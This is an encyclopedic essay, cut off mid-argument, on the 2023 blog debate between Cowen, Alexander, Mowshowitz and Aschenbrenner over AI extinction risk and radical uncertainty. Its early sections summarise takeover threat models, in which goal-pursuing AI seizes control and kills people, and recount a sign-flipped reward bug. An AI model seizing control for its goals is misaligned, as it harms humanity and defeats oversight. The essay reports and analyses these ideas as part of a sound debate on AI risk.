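# The radical uncertainty argument against acting on AI existential risk

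## The debate over AI extinction risk in early 2023

The radical uncertainty argument holds, roughly, that nobody can foresee where advanced AI will lead, that human extinction is one remote possibility among many, and that society, which cannot stand still anyway, should go ahead with the technology. The economist Tyler Cowen made this argument in March 2023 in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Within days, the writer Scott Alexander called it a fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. Two more writers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Leopold Aschenbrenner, also published long replies. The exchange lasted about seven weeks and took place mostly on blogs.

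### The danger in question

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Such a loss could occur even if people survived, for example if AI systems held all the power and humans had no way to take it back. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the population would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and participants in the debate pictured different things. Alexander thought that GPT-4, then the newest model, "sort of qualifies". Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023), asked readers to imagine every research project gaining 100 million of the world's smartest researchers. Fears of extinction are mainly about systems like the ones Aschenbrenner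 described and their successors, rather than chatbots that can pass exams.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend. A small mistake can defeat that intention. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For April 2023* (2023), Alexander described a coding bug at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that flipped the sign of the reward, the score a model learns to maximise. The researchers had told their human raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text. Because the bug turned low marks into high ones, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text while the team slept. This did no harm, because the team could look at the result in the morning and start again. Aschenbrenner was concerned about systems far more capable than their operators, and he thought nobody had a convincing technical plan for aligning them. He compared the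 problem to command and control of nuclear weapons.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, briefly explained why such a system would kill people. Suppose people build something that is more intelligent than they are, works faster and can copy itself. Somebody will eventually give it an ambitious goal; developers were already building tools to turn GPT models into agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision. Control over events is useful for most ambitious goals, so a system able to take control will tend to do so. Mowshowitz thought that most possible goals make no provision for human beings, so the system could kill people without hating them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued from evolution that competition would favour AI systems with dangerous traits, whatever any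 one developer wished.

Many people found this far-fetched. Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023), a blog post of 30 March, observed that computers had become vastly better at chess, drawing and conversation without ever resisting when their owners switched them off. On this view, they were like very sharp knives, which do not decide to cut. This objection concerned what AI is like, based on the programs of early 2023, whereas Cowen's concerned whether anybody could know such things in advance.

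Estimates varied widely among those who took the danger seriously. Cowen reported in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33%. Aschenbrenner, who called himself optimistic, gave about 5% for an existential catastrophe within twenty years. Both Alexander and Aschenbrenner cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5–10%. Even the low figures are high for an event of this kind, though the exact gaps between the estimates mean little because they are personal judgments and do not all cover the same outcome or period.

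### March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The company's announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted the same day, described the model as less capable than humans in many real-world situations but at human level on various professional and academic tests. It also said OpenAI had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, by which it meant making it more factual, easier to steer and better at refusing what it should refuse. This is a more everyday use of "aligning" than Aschenbrenner's.

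The release changed the politics of the subject. According to Alexander, people who had worked on it for years had assumed that the public would find their worries too strange, and that only some disaster, such as an AI destroying a city, would get policymakers' attention. Instead, a very good chatbot got it. Senior scientists had also begun to speak up. In his April links, Alexander quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, who had cut his estimate of the time to general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 or less. Asked about AI wiping out humanity, Hinton said it was "not inconceivable".

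Two public appeals followed at the end of the month. The first was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and if the laboratories would not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the six months, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check compliance. The letter also asked for longer-term measures:

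- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of large pools of computing power
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research

The letter was only partly about extinction. It warned of propaganda and job losses as well as "loss of control of our civilization", and it stated explicitly that it was not calling for a halt to AI development in general. Its precedents for restraint were human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics.

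The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement by his institute, Mila. Alexander's list of signatories also includes Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. Alexander was lukewarm about the demand itself because OpenAI, the laboratory most likely to train something larger than GPT-4 within six months, had already said that it did not plan to. He saw the letter as a compromise among people who were uneasy about AI for different reasons and wanted to show that there were many of them.

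The second appeal went much further. On 29 March TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI for some twenty years and had founded LessWrong, the online forum where much of the case for AI risk took shape. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky 2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Yudkowsky wrote that states should shut down the large clusters of graphics chips on which companies train their most powerful models, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, lowering the cap as training methods become more efficient. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some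 risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Yudkowsky rejected a six-month pause as too short for the work required. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he argued that the first serious failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

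Cowen published his post on 27 March, in the same week as these two documents but before either of them. The open letter is dated 22 March, but it seems to have become public only a day or two after Cowen's post, since Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, shared a link to it in the early hours of 29 March. Cowen was responding instead to a general mood and to years of argument on LessWrong, and he discussed halting or slowing AI before anyone had presented him with a formal proposal.

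### The writers and their texts

Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia and a co-founder of Marginal Revolution, one of the most widely read economics blogs. He also directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, according to The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. He runs a grant programme, Emergent Ventures, through which he has funded some work on alignment. In his post, he calls AI a "truly major, transformational technological advance". In 2026, he joined hundreds of economists and AI researchers in a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, as Ryan Bourne noted in *AI*, a Cato Institute podcast episode.

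Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In April 2023 he wrote that he would like ten or twenty years of very slow progress, with a great deal of money for alignment, after which "we would take the plunge". He did not advocate a permanent halt, and had begun to worry that opponents of AI might succeed in banning it for good.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, shares Cowen's enthusiasm for economic growth and for nearly every technology in history. He was also enthusiastic about GPT-4 and found its direct risks acceptable, but he feared what would come after it.

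Cowen had encouraged Aschenbrenner, calling him one of the best young economists he had met and advising him against graduate school, according to an interview excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters* (2024). In 2024 Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay on AGI that made him well known in the field.

The main texts, in order, are these:

- 27 March: Cowen's original post, an essay of a few pages without data or footnotes.
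- Between 27 and 30 March: Mowshowitz's reply, which goes through Cowen's post passage by passage and ends with a list of disagreements.
- By 30 March: Alexander's reply, shorter and sharper than Mowshowitz's, and apparently a little later. The economics writer Noah Smith had by then also published a piece broadly on Cowen's side.
- 30 March: Cowen's answer to Alexander, a single entry in a daily list of links, Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links*. He complained there of a "gross misrepresentation". In the same post he criticised the Time article and remarked on how few kinds of people had signed the pause letter, asking where the clergy, politicians and historians were. (Yang, at least, was a politician.)
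- Early April: a further response from Alexander, which he announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*.
- By 4 April: Cowen's post on Hendrycks's paper, in which he asked for a formal model of the evolutionary argument. The date comes from a blogger's reaction, New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023).
- 6 April: Aschenbrenner's reply, an essay that grew out of a debate with Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference. The date is the one given in a bibliographic entry for Aschenbrenner. He had read both Alexander and Mowshowitz, and also Cowen's complaint that neither had dealt with history or with China.
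- 10 or 11 April: Cowen's request, on Marginal Revolution (2023), for a refereed paper that models the risk from AGI. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, answered in the comments, and Cowen gave the answer a post of its own.
- Early May: a reprint of the March post in The Free Press, an online magazine, under the byline Cowen (2023). It appeared in the week Hinton left Google and began to warn publicly about AI. Apart from light editing and a short explanation of the term AGI, the text is that of 27 March.
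- 15 May: an interview with the economist Russ Roberts on his podcast, EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where Cowen repeated the request for a model, this time addressing it to Yudkowsky and his allies.

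## Cowen's argument and the charge of fallacy

Cowen's Marginal Revolution post is loosely structured. He begins with history, turns to the limits of prediction, and then argues from geopolitics to his recommendation. Much of the dispute that followed was about which of his claims he meant to support which others, so it helps to lay out the steps in order.

He starts from two features of life that nearly every living American has known: American dominance, with the physical safety that came with it, and the absence of truly radical technological change. People who have known only these conditions have lived in a bubble "outside of history". AI is about to end the second, he thinks, and events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the first. The argument then runs as follows, in words close to his own:

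1. Nobody is good at predicting the long-term or even the medium-term results of radical technological change. People can do the short term, imperfectly.
2. The correct response to predictions of doom is therefore "radical agnosticism", on which all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely.
3. Long arguments for doom create an "illusion of predictability". They also lean towards pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a working order.
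4. The old stability is going to end anyway, and probably soon, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose.
5. AI can bring immense benefits, and it may keep America ahead of China a little longer.
6. So "we should take the plunge".

Cowen supports the first step with the examples of the printing press, fossil fuels and fire. He spends longest on the press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and had some part in the Wars of Religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea of this. Cowen adds that anyone replaying world history would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat". So he draws a second lesson besides the one about prediction, which is that radical technologies have been worth having on balance even though nobody foresaw their effects. Most of the post's optimism comes from this second lesson.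 He writes that the good from AI "will considerably outweigh the bad", though he expects a great deal of bad in absolute terms.

The agnosticism in the second step applies to optimists as well as pessimists. Cowen calls nearly all the reactions he has seen, from both groups, "copes", meaning ways of coping with a situation that people cannot grasp. He does not present agnosticism as a reason to neglect safety. In the same paragraph, he supports constructive work on alignment, of the kind people do to improve any technology, and mentions that he has paid for some of it.

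In the third step, Cowen offers an explanation for why intelligent people believe they have foreseen the future of AI, if nobody can foresee it. A person who tries to imagine from scratch how a society with superhuman AI would hold together has to imagine its prices, laws and habits, and countless small adjustments that nobody will have planned. Most of this is beyond anyone's imagination, whereas the end of that society can be described in one word ("boom!"). The longer the person tries, the more convincing that ending becomes. Cowen writes that at some point one's "inner Hayekian" has to step in, referring to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who stressed how much of social order no single mind can grasp.

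Cowen introduces the fourth step with the obvious objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option. Once people accept this, the question becomes whether "we at least get something for our trouble". In the fifth step, he lists the benefits as cheaper intelligence, a longer American lead and help with other existential risks. He also appeals to character, asking what kind of civilisation lacks the confidence to face "a big dose of more intelligence". In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, Mowshowitz answered that a civilisation that wants to survive would lack that confidence.

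### One argument about belief and another about action

Steps 1 to 3 concern what anybody can know about the future of AI, and steps 4 to 6 concern what to do. Cowen combines the two groups with the phrase "given this radical uncertainty", but each makes sense without the other and supports a different conclusion.

Even if the first three steps are right, the argument about knowledge alone shows at most that a reader should stop giving extinction a high probability on the strength of long chains of reasoning. It does not settle whether to build the technology. A passenger who has no idea whether a plane can land has no reason to think it will crash, but still has an excellent reason to stay off it. Cowen plainly saw this gap, since he raised the plane example himself and then added premises to address it.

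The practical argument by itself supports "do not slow down", and it is compatible with any opinion about the danger. A person could agree with Alexander that extinction has a 33% chance and still think that nobody can do anything useful about the speed of AI. Mowshowitz made this point with figures that he invented and did not endorse. Suppose that building AGI quickly in America has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that leaving it to China has a 75% chance. Then perhaps America should go ahead "with heavy hearts". But he would not accept pretending that "the 50% risk is undefined and therefore almost zero". He also observed that the China argument, even if true, does not affect what one should expect to happen.

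A little algebra shows what the practical argument depends on. Write p for the probability of extinction if America presses on, and q for the probability if it holds back. Let a surviving world be worth G in the first case and H in the second, and count extinction as zero. Then pressing on is better on average when

(1 − p) × G > (1 − q) × H.

With Mowshowitz's figures, the chance of survival is 50% if America presses on and 25% if it holds back. Pressing on is the better choice as long as G, the value of the world it leads to, is more than half of H, the value of the world that holding back leads to. Suppose instead that holding back would raise the chance of survival to 75%. Pressing on is then better only if G is more than one and a half times H. The chance of survival if America presses on is 50% in both cases, but the advice changes because it depends on how much difference holding back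 would make. Cowen's reason for thinking it would make little difference is his fourth step, the no-stasis premise.

The same formula also supports not slowing down if p is tiny, because then no delay can add much safety and the decision depends on the benefits of AI. The argument about knowledge could therefore help the practical one, but only if it establishes that extinction is improbable. Strict agnosticism, which takes no view on p, does not establish this. To conclude both that doom is not credible and that slowing down is a mistake, Cowen needs both groups of steps, or a version of the first group strong enough to show that p is small.

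Mowshowitz suspected that the argument also relied on a premise from Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*. As he reads the book, economic growth creates more value over the long run than anything else people could aim at, even if it takes forms they would not have chosen. A person who holds this view and cannot foresee a technology's effects would build it by default. Mowshowitz largely shares that default but abandons it for systems more capable than people, because he expects most futures that begin with such systems to be bad. The case for the default also depends on how likely growth is to continue, and extinction would end growth.

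The two groups of steps are in some tension. In the fifth step Cowen says what AI will probably do for knowledge, for safety from other dangers and for the balance of power, although he says in the first that nobody can predict such things. *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023), posted on the philosophy blog Daily Nous the day after Cowen's post, makes a similar objection to his starting point, that it is "itself a bold prediction" to say AI will overturn most people's lives and be as unpredictable in its effects as fire. Cowen can fairly answer that a person can expect a great upheaval without knowing what it will bring, as when a large war breaks out. He can also say that a few more years of American leadership is a short-term forecast, which his first step permits. But his claim that the good will considerably outweigh the bad is a long-term forecast about the direction of change. If that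 claim rests on the record of earlier technologies, then the record allows some long-term forecasting, and the first step is too strong as he wrote it.

The no-stasis premise is also ambiguous. In the post, Cowen says that people are going ahead with "something (if only chaos)". If they "do nothing", he warns, they will be thrown back into history anyway and perhaps get nothing in return. Here he leaves open the possibility of turning AI down but argues that it would be a poor choice. A few lines later, "we already have taken the plunge" suggests that no choice remains. The first version is advice, which somebody who thinks the risk is high can dispute by weighing the downsides differently. The second is a factual claim about companies and governments.

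### The two-line fallacy

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reduces Cowen's case to two lines. The first is a statement of complete ignorance, ending "we have literally no idea how it could go", and the second is the conclusion, "Therefore, it'll be fine." This is the safe uncertainty fallacy, which infers that things will be fine because nobody knows how they will go.

Complete ignorance about an outcome favours a good result no more than a bad one, so one could equally conclude "therefore, we are doomed". Concluding that things will be fine requires a further premise that gives some reason to expect a good outcome. Alexander separated this criticism from the question of whether AI is dangerous. He estimated about a two-in-three chance that humanity would survive and Cowen would tease him for having worried, but wrote that the argument would still be a bad one even if AI never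 did anything wrong.

Alexander thought he had seen this reasoning before, in debates about when advanced AI would arrive. He says that for years people treated the impossibility of predicting the date as a reason to assume it was far off. AI then advanced faster than most of them expected. If a person has no idea when something will happen, he remarked, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'". The example illustrates the pattern well, but it is not evidence about extinction, since faster progress than expected is compatible with any outcome.

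Normally, Alexander wrote, he would now restate his opponent's case in its strongest form, but he had trouble working out what that was. He tried three readings:

- **Low base rate.** Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, and uncertain arguments cannot move anyone far from that starting point.
- **Many scenarios.** There are perhaps a hundred ways the future could go, and extinction is only one of them, so its chance is about 1%.
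- **No proof.** If nobody can prove that a scenario is true, everyone has to treat its probability as zero.

Alexander rejected all three readings, using an imaginary alien starship approaching Earth to argue against the first two. The readings differ in how well they match Cowen's post. The first, a low base rate, fits the passages on printing and fire if one reads them as a record of inventions that did not destroy the world. Alexander tied the second to Cowen's remark that all possibilities are "distant". The third has the least support. Cowen says in the post that he will not argue with the pessimists on their terms, but he sets no standard of proof there, and he began asking for a formal model only in April.

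Alexander also objected to Cowen's phrase "distant possibility", which could mean 33%, the 5–10% given by the median AI researcher, or 1%. He suspected that Cowen had no figure in mind. The phrase lets a writer concede that the risk is above zero, and so avoid a charge of arrogance, while still telling readers not to worry. Alexander doubted that Cowen had checked whether any one number was both high enough to avoid that charge and low enough to justify not worrying. His own rule was that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a 50% probability, and that anyone who gives another figure is relying on more than uncertainty and should say what it is.

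All three readings, and the complaint about the number, concern Cowen's first three steps. Alexander answers the practical side only with a joke. He quotes Cowen's line that America designed its decentralised society so that it could take the plunge, calls it nonsense, and replies that American society is superb at strangling innovation and that its obstructionists and overactive regulators could for once save the world.

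### "A gross misrepresentation"

Cowen replied on 30 March, in the second item of his daily links on Marginal Revolution. He wrote that he was "a big fan of Scott's" but that Alexander's post was "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote", and that the two-line restatement was not his argument. He then listed what Alexander had left out. The table compares each item with the two original posts.

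| What Cowen said was missing | In Cowen's post of 27 March | In Alexander's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI is happening anyway | Yes, mainly as the end of stasis | Only the closing lines, which he answers with the joke about regulators |
| Historical reasoning | Yes, through printing, fossil fuels and fire | He quotes the examples, but treats past inventions only as a possible base rate |
| Hayek and Knightian uncertainty | Hayek in one aside; Knight's name does not appear, though "radical uncertainty" does | He quotes the aside and discusses neither |
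| China | Yes, with the claim that no international deal is possible | Nothing |
| Safety cannot improve until people see more of the progress | No | Nothing |
| Long rationalist arguments have a negative bias | Yes, at some length | He quotes the passage in full and does not answer it |

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they cannot. Cowen's complaint on this point is partly fair. A reader who knew the economics would have recognised the idea behind "radical uncertainty", but Cowen had not explained it, and one joking mention of an "inner Hayekian" gave a critic little to engage with. The point about safety is new, so Alexander could not have ignored it. In the March post Cowen supports alignment work without saying that it has to wait for better systems. In his answer he claims that people "can't fix for more safety until we see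 more of the progress", which would make going ahead with AI development part of the safety work.

The other four items are in the March post. Cowen called the China argument "all-critical" and also called it critical that AI is happening anyway, which he now explained in more detail. He said GPT models were very popular consumer products that cost little to run and had valuable uses in business and the military. Several institutions already had them. Ordinary people did not find them repellent the way they do human cloning. The federal consumer product safety agency was not about to ban them, and there was "remarkably little panic about AGI in DC". Open-source models were also spreading. He wrote that no abstract argument with many steps could undo this reality, so the discussion ought to start from it.

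Cowen does not define historical reasoning, but he seems to have meant a method as well as a set of examples. Someone using the method starts with what powerful institutions are likely to do and how similar episodes went, and distrusts conclusions derived from definitions. Cowen charged that the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, could process only a narrow range of arguments. He compared them to public health officials in the pandemic, who had "the expertise" but in his view understood little about how society works. He applied the same method to Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on rogue data centres, which had appeared the day before. If an argument consistently leads to that conclusion, he wrote, perhaps its method and premises need "a rather radical reexamination".

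In March Cowen had argued from what nobody can know to what people should do. Here he argues in the opposite direction, treating an unacceptable policy as evidence against a belief about danger. Such an inference can be sound, because premises that entail an absurd conclusion cannot all be true. But besides the danger, the case for airstrikes assumes that a treaty would need military enforcement and that the enforcement would work. Alexander put the risk at one in three and wanted ten or twenty years of slow progress, so it was possible to accept a large danger without accepting airstrikes.

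Alexander replied again in the comments, and told readers in Astral Codex Ten's open thread that part of the discussion was about whether he had misunderstood the original post. Mowshowitz summarised this second reply in his weekly newsletter, *AI #6* (2023), and called the exchange "a failure to communicate". According to Mowshowitz, Alexander still found it hard to understand Cowen's perspective. He accepted that Washington, China and the rest were worth discussing, but said they had little bearing on what would physically happen if somebody built a highly intelligent machine, or on whether building one would be wise. He treated whether anyone has a good way to prevent it as a separate question, and wanted each discussed on its merits.

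He offered climate change as a comparison. Suppose somebody warns about global warming and is told that nothing can be done, because national security officials care more about beating China, and China will not stop burning coal. That is a real obstacle, and people who want to limit warming have to deal with it, but it does not reduce the warming and was not a good reason to give up. People built support over the years and achieved a fair amount. Mowshowitz added that humanity had been lucky that solar and wind power turned out to be competitive on price, and that it would be wonderful if aligned AI did too.

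The comparison with climate change is effective against the claim that inevitability settles the question of danger, but weaker against Cowen's case as a whole. Climate scientists have physical models and a long record of measurements, so a reasonable person could not profess radical agnosticism about the danger. Someone who accepts Cowen's first three steps will say that the AI case lacks such models and measurements.

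### Was the charge fair?

Alexander's quotations omit a good deal of Cowen's post, including the paragraph in which Cowen recommends radical agnosticism and supports work on alignment. That paragraph comes between the passage on fire and the passage on people arguing themselves into worry. Alexander quotes both passages and puts "Therefore, it'll be fine" between them. A reader who had only Alexander's version would not learn that Cowen was funding safety research.

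The second gap matters more. Between saying that AI risk "should not impress you very much" and concluding "So we should take the plunge", Cowen writes five paragraphs, which cover the plane, the end of stasis, the benefits, China and the remarks on civilisation. Alexander's post leaves them out, so the word "so" seems to refer to the uncertainty instead of to those paragraphs. Cowen's protest is justified on this point, because the omission makes his whole recommendation look like an inference from ignorance when he had given practical reasons for it, good or bad.

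He also never writes that it will be fine. He expects panic, great upheavals in people's fortunes, and a large absolute amount of harm. He concludes that society should go ahead, which is compatible with thinking that doing so is dangerous.

But Cowen's text does contain the fallacy, or something very near it. He writes "No one can foresee those futures!" and in the same paragraph calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility" that should not much impress anyone. He is "distressed" when people come to see it as a major concern. These are judgments about how seriously to take the risk, and he supports them mainly by saying that the future is unforeseeable.

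A defender could point to the rest of the sentence, where Cowen says the risk is distant "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". Perhaps he means only that any detailed picture of the future, including a utopian one, is unlikely to come true. That is consistent with agnosticism, but it gives no reason for calm, because it applies equally to the futures in which everyone survives. Distance is a reason not to worry about extinction only if extinction is more distant than the alternatives, and Cowen has given no argument from uncertainty for that. The missing paragraph would have helped Alexander here, because its phrase about all specific scenarios being "pretty unlikely" is the post's clearest statement of the reasoning he was attacking.

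Other readers' responses suggest that selective quotation did not create the impression. Mowshowitz went through the whole post passage by passage, including the parts on stasis and China, and objected to the same step from "all things are possible" to doom being distant and not worth worrying about. When a commenter wrote that Cowen seemed to treat uncertainty as evidence against risk, the reverse of what people normally do, Mowshowitz agreed, adding that Cowen treated it as evidence against any particular risk. Further or Alternatively, whose author was not worried about AI either, summarised the post as telling people not to worry. Some readers took the post more as Cowen would have wanted. Daily Nous treated it as a plea for humility about predictions. *Wizards and prophets of AI*, a draft essay on the Progress Forum, lists the opinions of several well-known people, from Yudkowsky's certainty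 of doom to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's implied figure of under 2%, and gives Cowen's as "we just can't know".

The charge is therefore fair to Cowen's argument about belief, but not to his post as a whole. Alexander is right that "distant" does not follow from "nobody can foresee", but he treated that inference as Cowen's whole argument and barely addressed the practical one. His later distinction between danger and prevention is a good reason to discuss the two separately, but it does not excuse quoting the practical conclusion as though Cowen had drawn it from the uncertainty.

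A stronger version of Cowen's first argument was available to both of them. Its premises are that the future of AI is unforeseeable, that the arguments for doom have a known slant, and that earlier radical technologies were worth having. Unlike the premises of the two-line version, these give some reason to expect a good outcome. A slant is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk, but someone still has to judge by how much. Alexander's 33% is odds of one to two. A reader who thought long arguments had inflated those odds tenfold would cut them to one to twenty, or just under 5%, which is close to Aschenbrenner's figure and far from negligible.

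Cowen would probably refuse the calculation and say that there was never a well-founded 33% to correct. Alexander's rule of giving 50% to a statement we know nothing about works only if ignorance can always be turned into a number. According to Knight's idea of uncertainty, which Cowen accused Alexander of ignoring, it cannot always be. If Knight is right, Alexander's demand for a percentage is misplaced, but Cowen's "distant" is also hard to defend, since it too is a claim about probability.

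## What radical uncertainty is

Cowen accused Alexander of ignoring radical uncertainty, an idea that is about a century old. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases in which people know, from calculation or statistics, how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases too nearly unique for anyone to form such a group. "Radical uncertainty" is a later name for much the same condition, in which nobody can give well-founded probabilities.

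Knight was trying to explain business profit. A fire insurer does not know which houses will burn, but it knows roughly how many will, so it can treat the losses as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such figure, because no other factory extension is similar enough to be much help. Knight stressed that the manufacturer still makes an estimate and also judges how far to trust it. He thought uniqueness was a matter of degree, since nothing is wholly unlike everything else and people can always form a group if they define similarity loosely enough.

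Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, ranked examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His most uncertain examples included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. About these, he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, and that they act as if they had weighed every outcome by its probability.

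In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, replace the distinction between risk and uncertainty with one between resolvable and radical uncertainty. They call uncertainty resolvable if people can remove it by looking something up or can describe it with a known probability distribution. Under radical uncertainty people can do neither, and often they do not even know what kinds of things might happen. The book's description gives the example of smartphones. Nobody in 2000 knew what a smartphone was, so nobody could have predicted how many people would buy one in 2020.

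A roulette wheel, a horse race and the world fifty years after a new technology differ in how much is known about the possible outcomes and their chances. A European wheel has 37 pockets, so each number has a 1 in 37 chance. A horse race has a complete list of possible winners, but nobody can calculate their chances. Bettors rely on judgment, but there are enough races to check whether the horses they rate at 20% win about a fifth of the time. For the world fifty years after a new technology, there is no list of outcomes and no long series of similar trials.

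Advanced AI looks most like the last of these, so Cowen's term is reasonable. But Knight and Keynes support him less than he suggests. Knight wrote that when people face a single case in isolation, they act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. He thought intelligent people hardly ever see a case as wholly isolated, and the only exception he allowed was a decision that risks a person's whole fortune or life. For humanity, a decision that risks extinction is of that kind, so on Knight's account people facing it would treat their best estimate much as they treat any other probability.

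In a passage of his *General Theory* quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Keynes's General Theory, chapter 12* (2009), Keynes says that investors who do not know what will happen adopt the convention of assuming that the present state of affairs will continue unless they have specific reasons to expect a change. They do not really believe this, and they know from experience that it is most unlikely. He says they also cannot justify it by claiming that a person who knows nothing is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. Keynes therefore does not support the assumption that life will go on as before, but he would also have rejected Alexander's rule of giving 50% to a statement one knows nothing about.

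### Ellsberg's urn

People treat unknown odds differently from known ones. The standard demonstration, from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), uses an imaginary urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| The bet wins on | Chance of winning | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
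| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 | Between $0 and $67 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 | Between $33 and $100 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred betting on red to betting on black, but preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Each choice seems sensible, but no set of probabilities can explain both. If people choose red over black because they think it more likely to win, they must think the chance of black is below red's known 1/3. Yellow wins in both of the other bets, so anyone who prefers "black or yellow" for the same reason must think the chance of black is above 1/3. Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices. Leonard Savage, whose axioms of rational choice rule out this pattern, made the same choices when Ellsberg offered him the bets.

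These people avoided unknown odds whether the bet was on black or against it. If they had avoided black because they thought there were few black balls, they would have wanted to bet against black by taking "red or yellow", but they did not want that bet either. Their dislike of unknown odds was therefore compatible with having no opinion about how many black balls there were.

Ellsberg described such people as acting as though the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates, without actually expecting the worst. Most passengers would treat Cowen's plane this way, which would make them more cautious, though it does not follow that they are right to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some later experiments found the pattern less common than its fame suggests. It also reports another explanation for the pattern, that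 people have learned to suspect anyone who offers them a bet on odds they cannot see.

### One number or a range

Alexander's demand for a percentage comes from the Bayesian view of belief. Bayesians hold that a rational person has a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, in every statement they can consider, and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. On this view, Knight's uncertainty is only risk with less evidence behind it. Bayesians infer people's credences from how they would bet, even when people deny having a number. For example, someone who would pay at most $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if a claim is true, and nothing otherwise, has a credence of 45% in that claim. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but the ticket could instead pay if people are still alive in 2100.

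The best objection is that a single number can fail to show how little a person knows. Suppose one coin has come up heads in exactly 50 of 100 tosses, and another, which may be biased, has never been tossed. A Bayesian will typically give heads a credence of 50% for both coins, although the evidence is very different. Bayesians answer that the difference affects how much each credence changes with new evidence. If a person starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, seeing the untested coin land heads once raises their credence in another head from 50% to 67%. One more head from the tested coin raises it only to about 50.5%. This is a good answer, but it does not justify the preference many people would have for betting on the tested coin.

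Unlike the coins, the example in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010) has no obvious number to start from. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga offers 54%, 91% and 18% as possible probabilities that the next object will be toothpaste, and it is hard to see what would make any of them correct. Sceptics about AI forecasts have much the same doubt about 33%.

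Some philosophers therefore allow imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a range or, more exactly, a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of exactly 1/3, while their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3. Someone whose range for extinction from AI is 1% to 40% can say that extinction is less likely than a coin landing heads, because every member agrees. They cannot say whether it is more or less likely than rolling a six, because the members disagree.

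Elga raised the toothpaste example but argued that such ranges are still irrational. Suppose a person's range for rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%, and they know that somebody will offer them two bets in quick succession.

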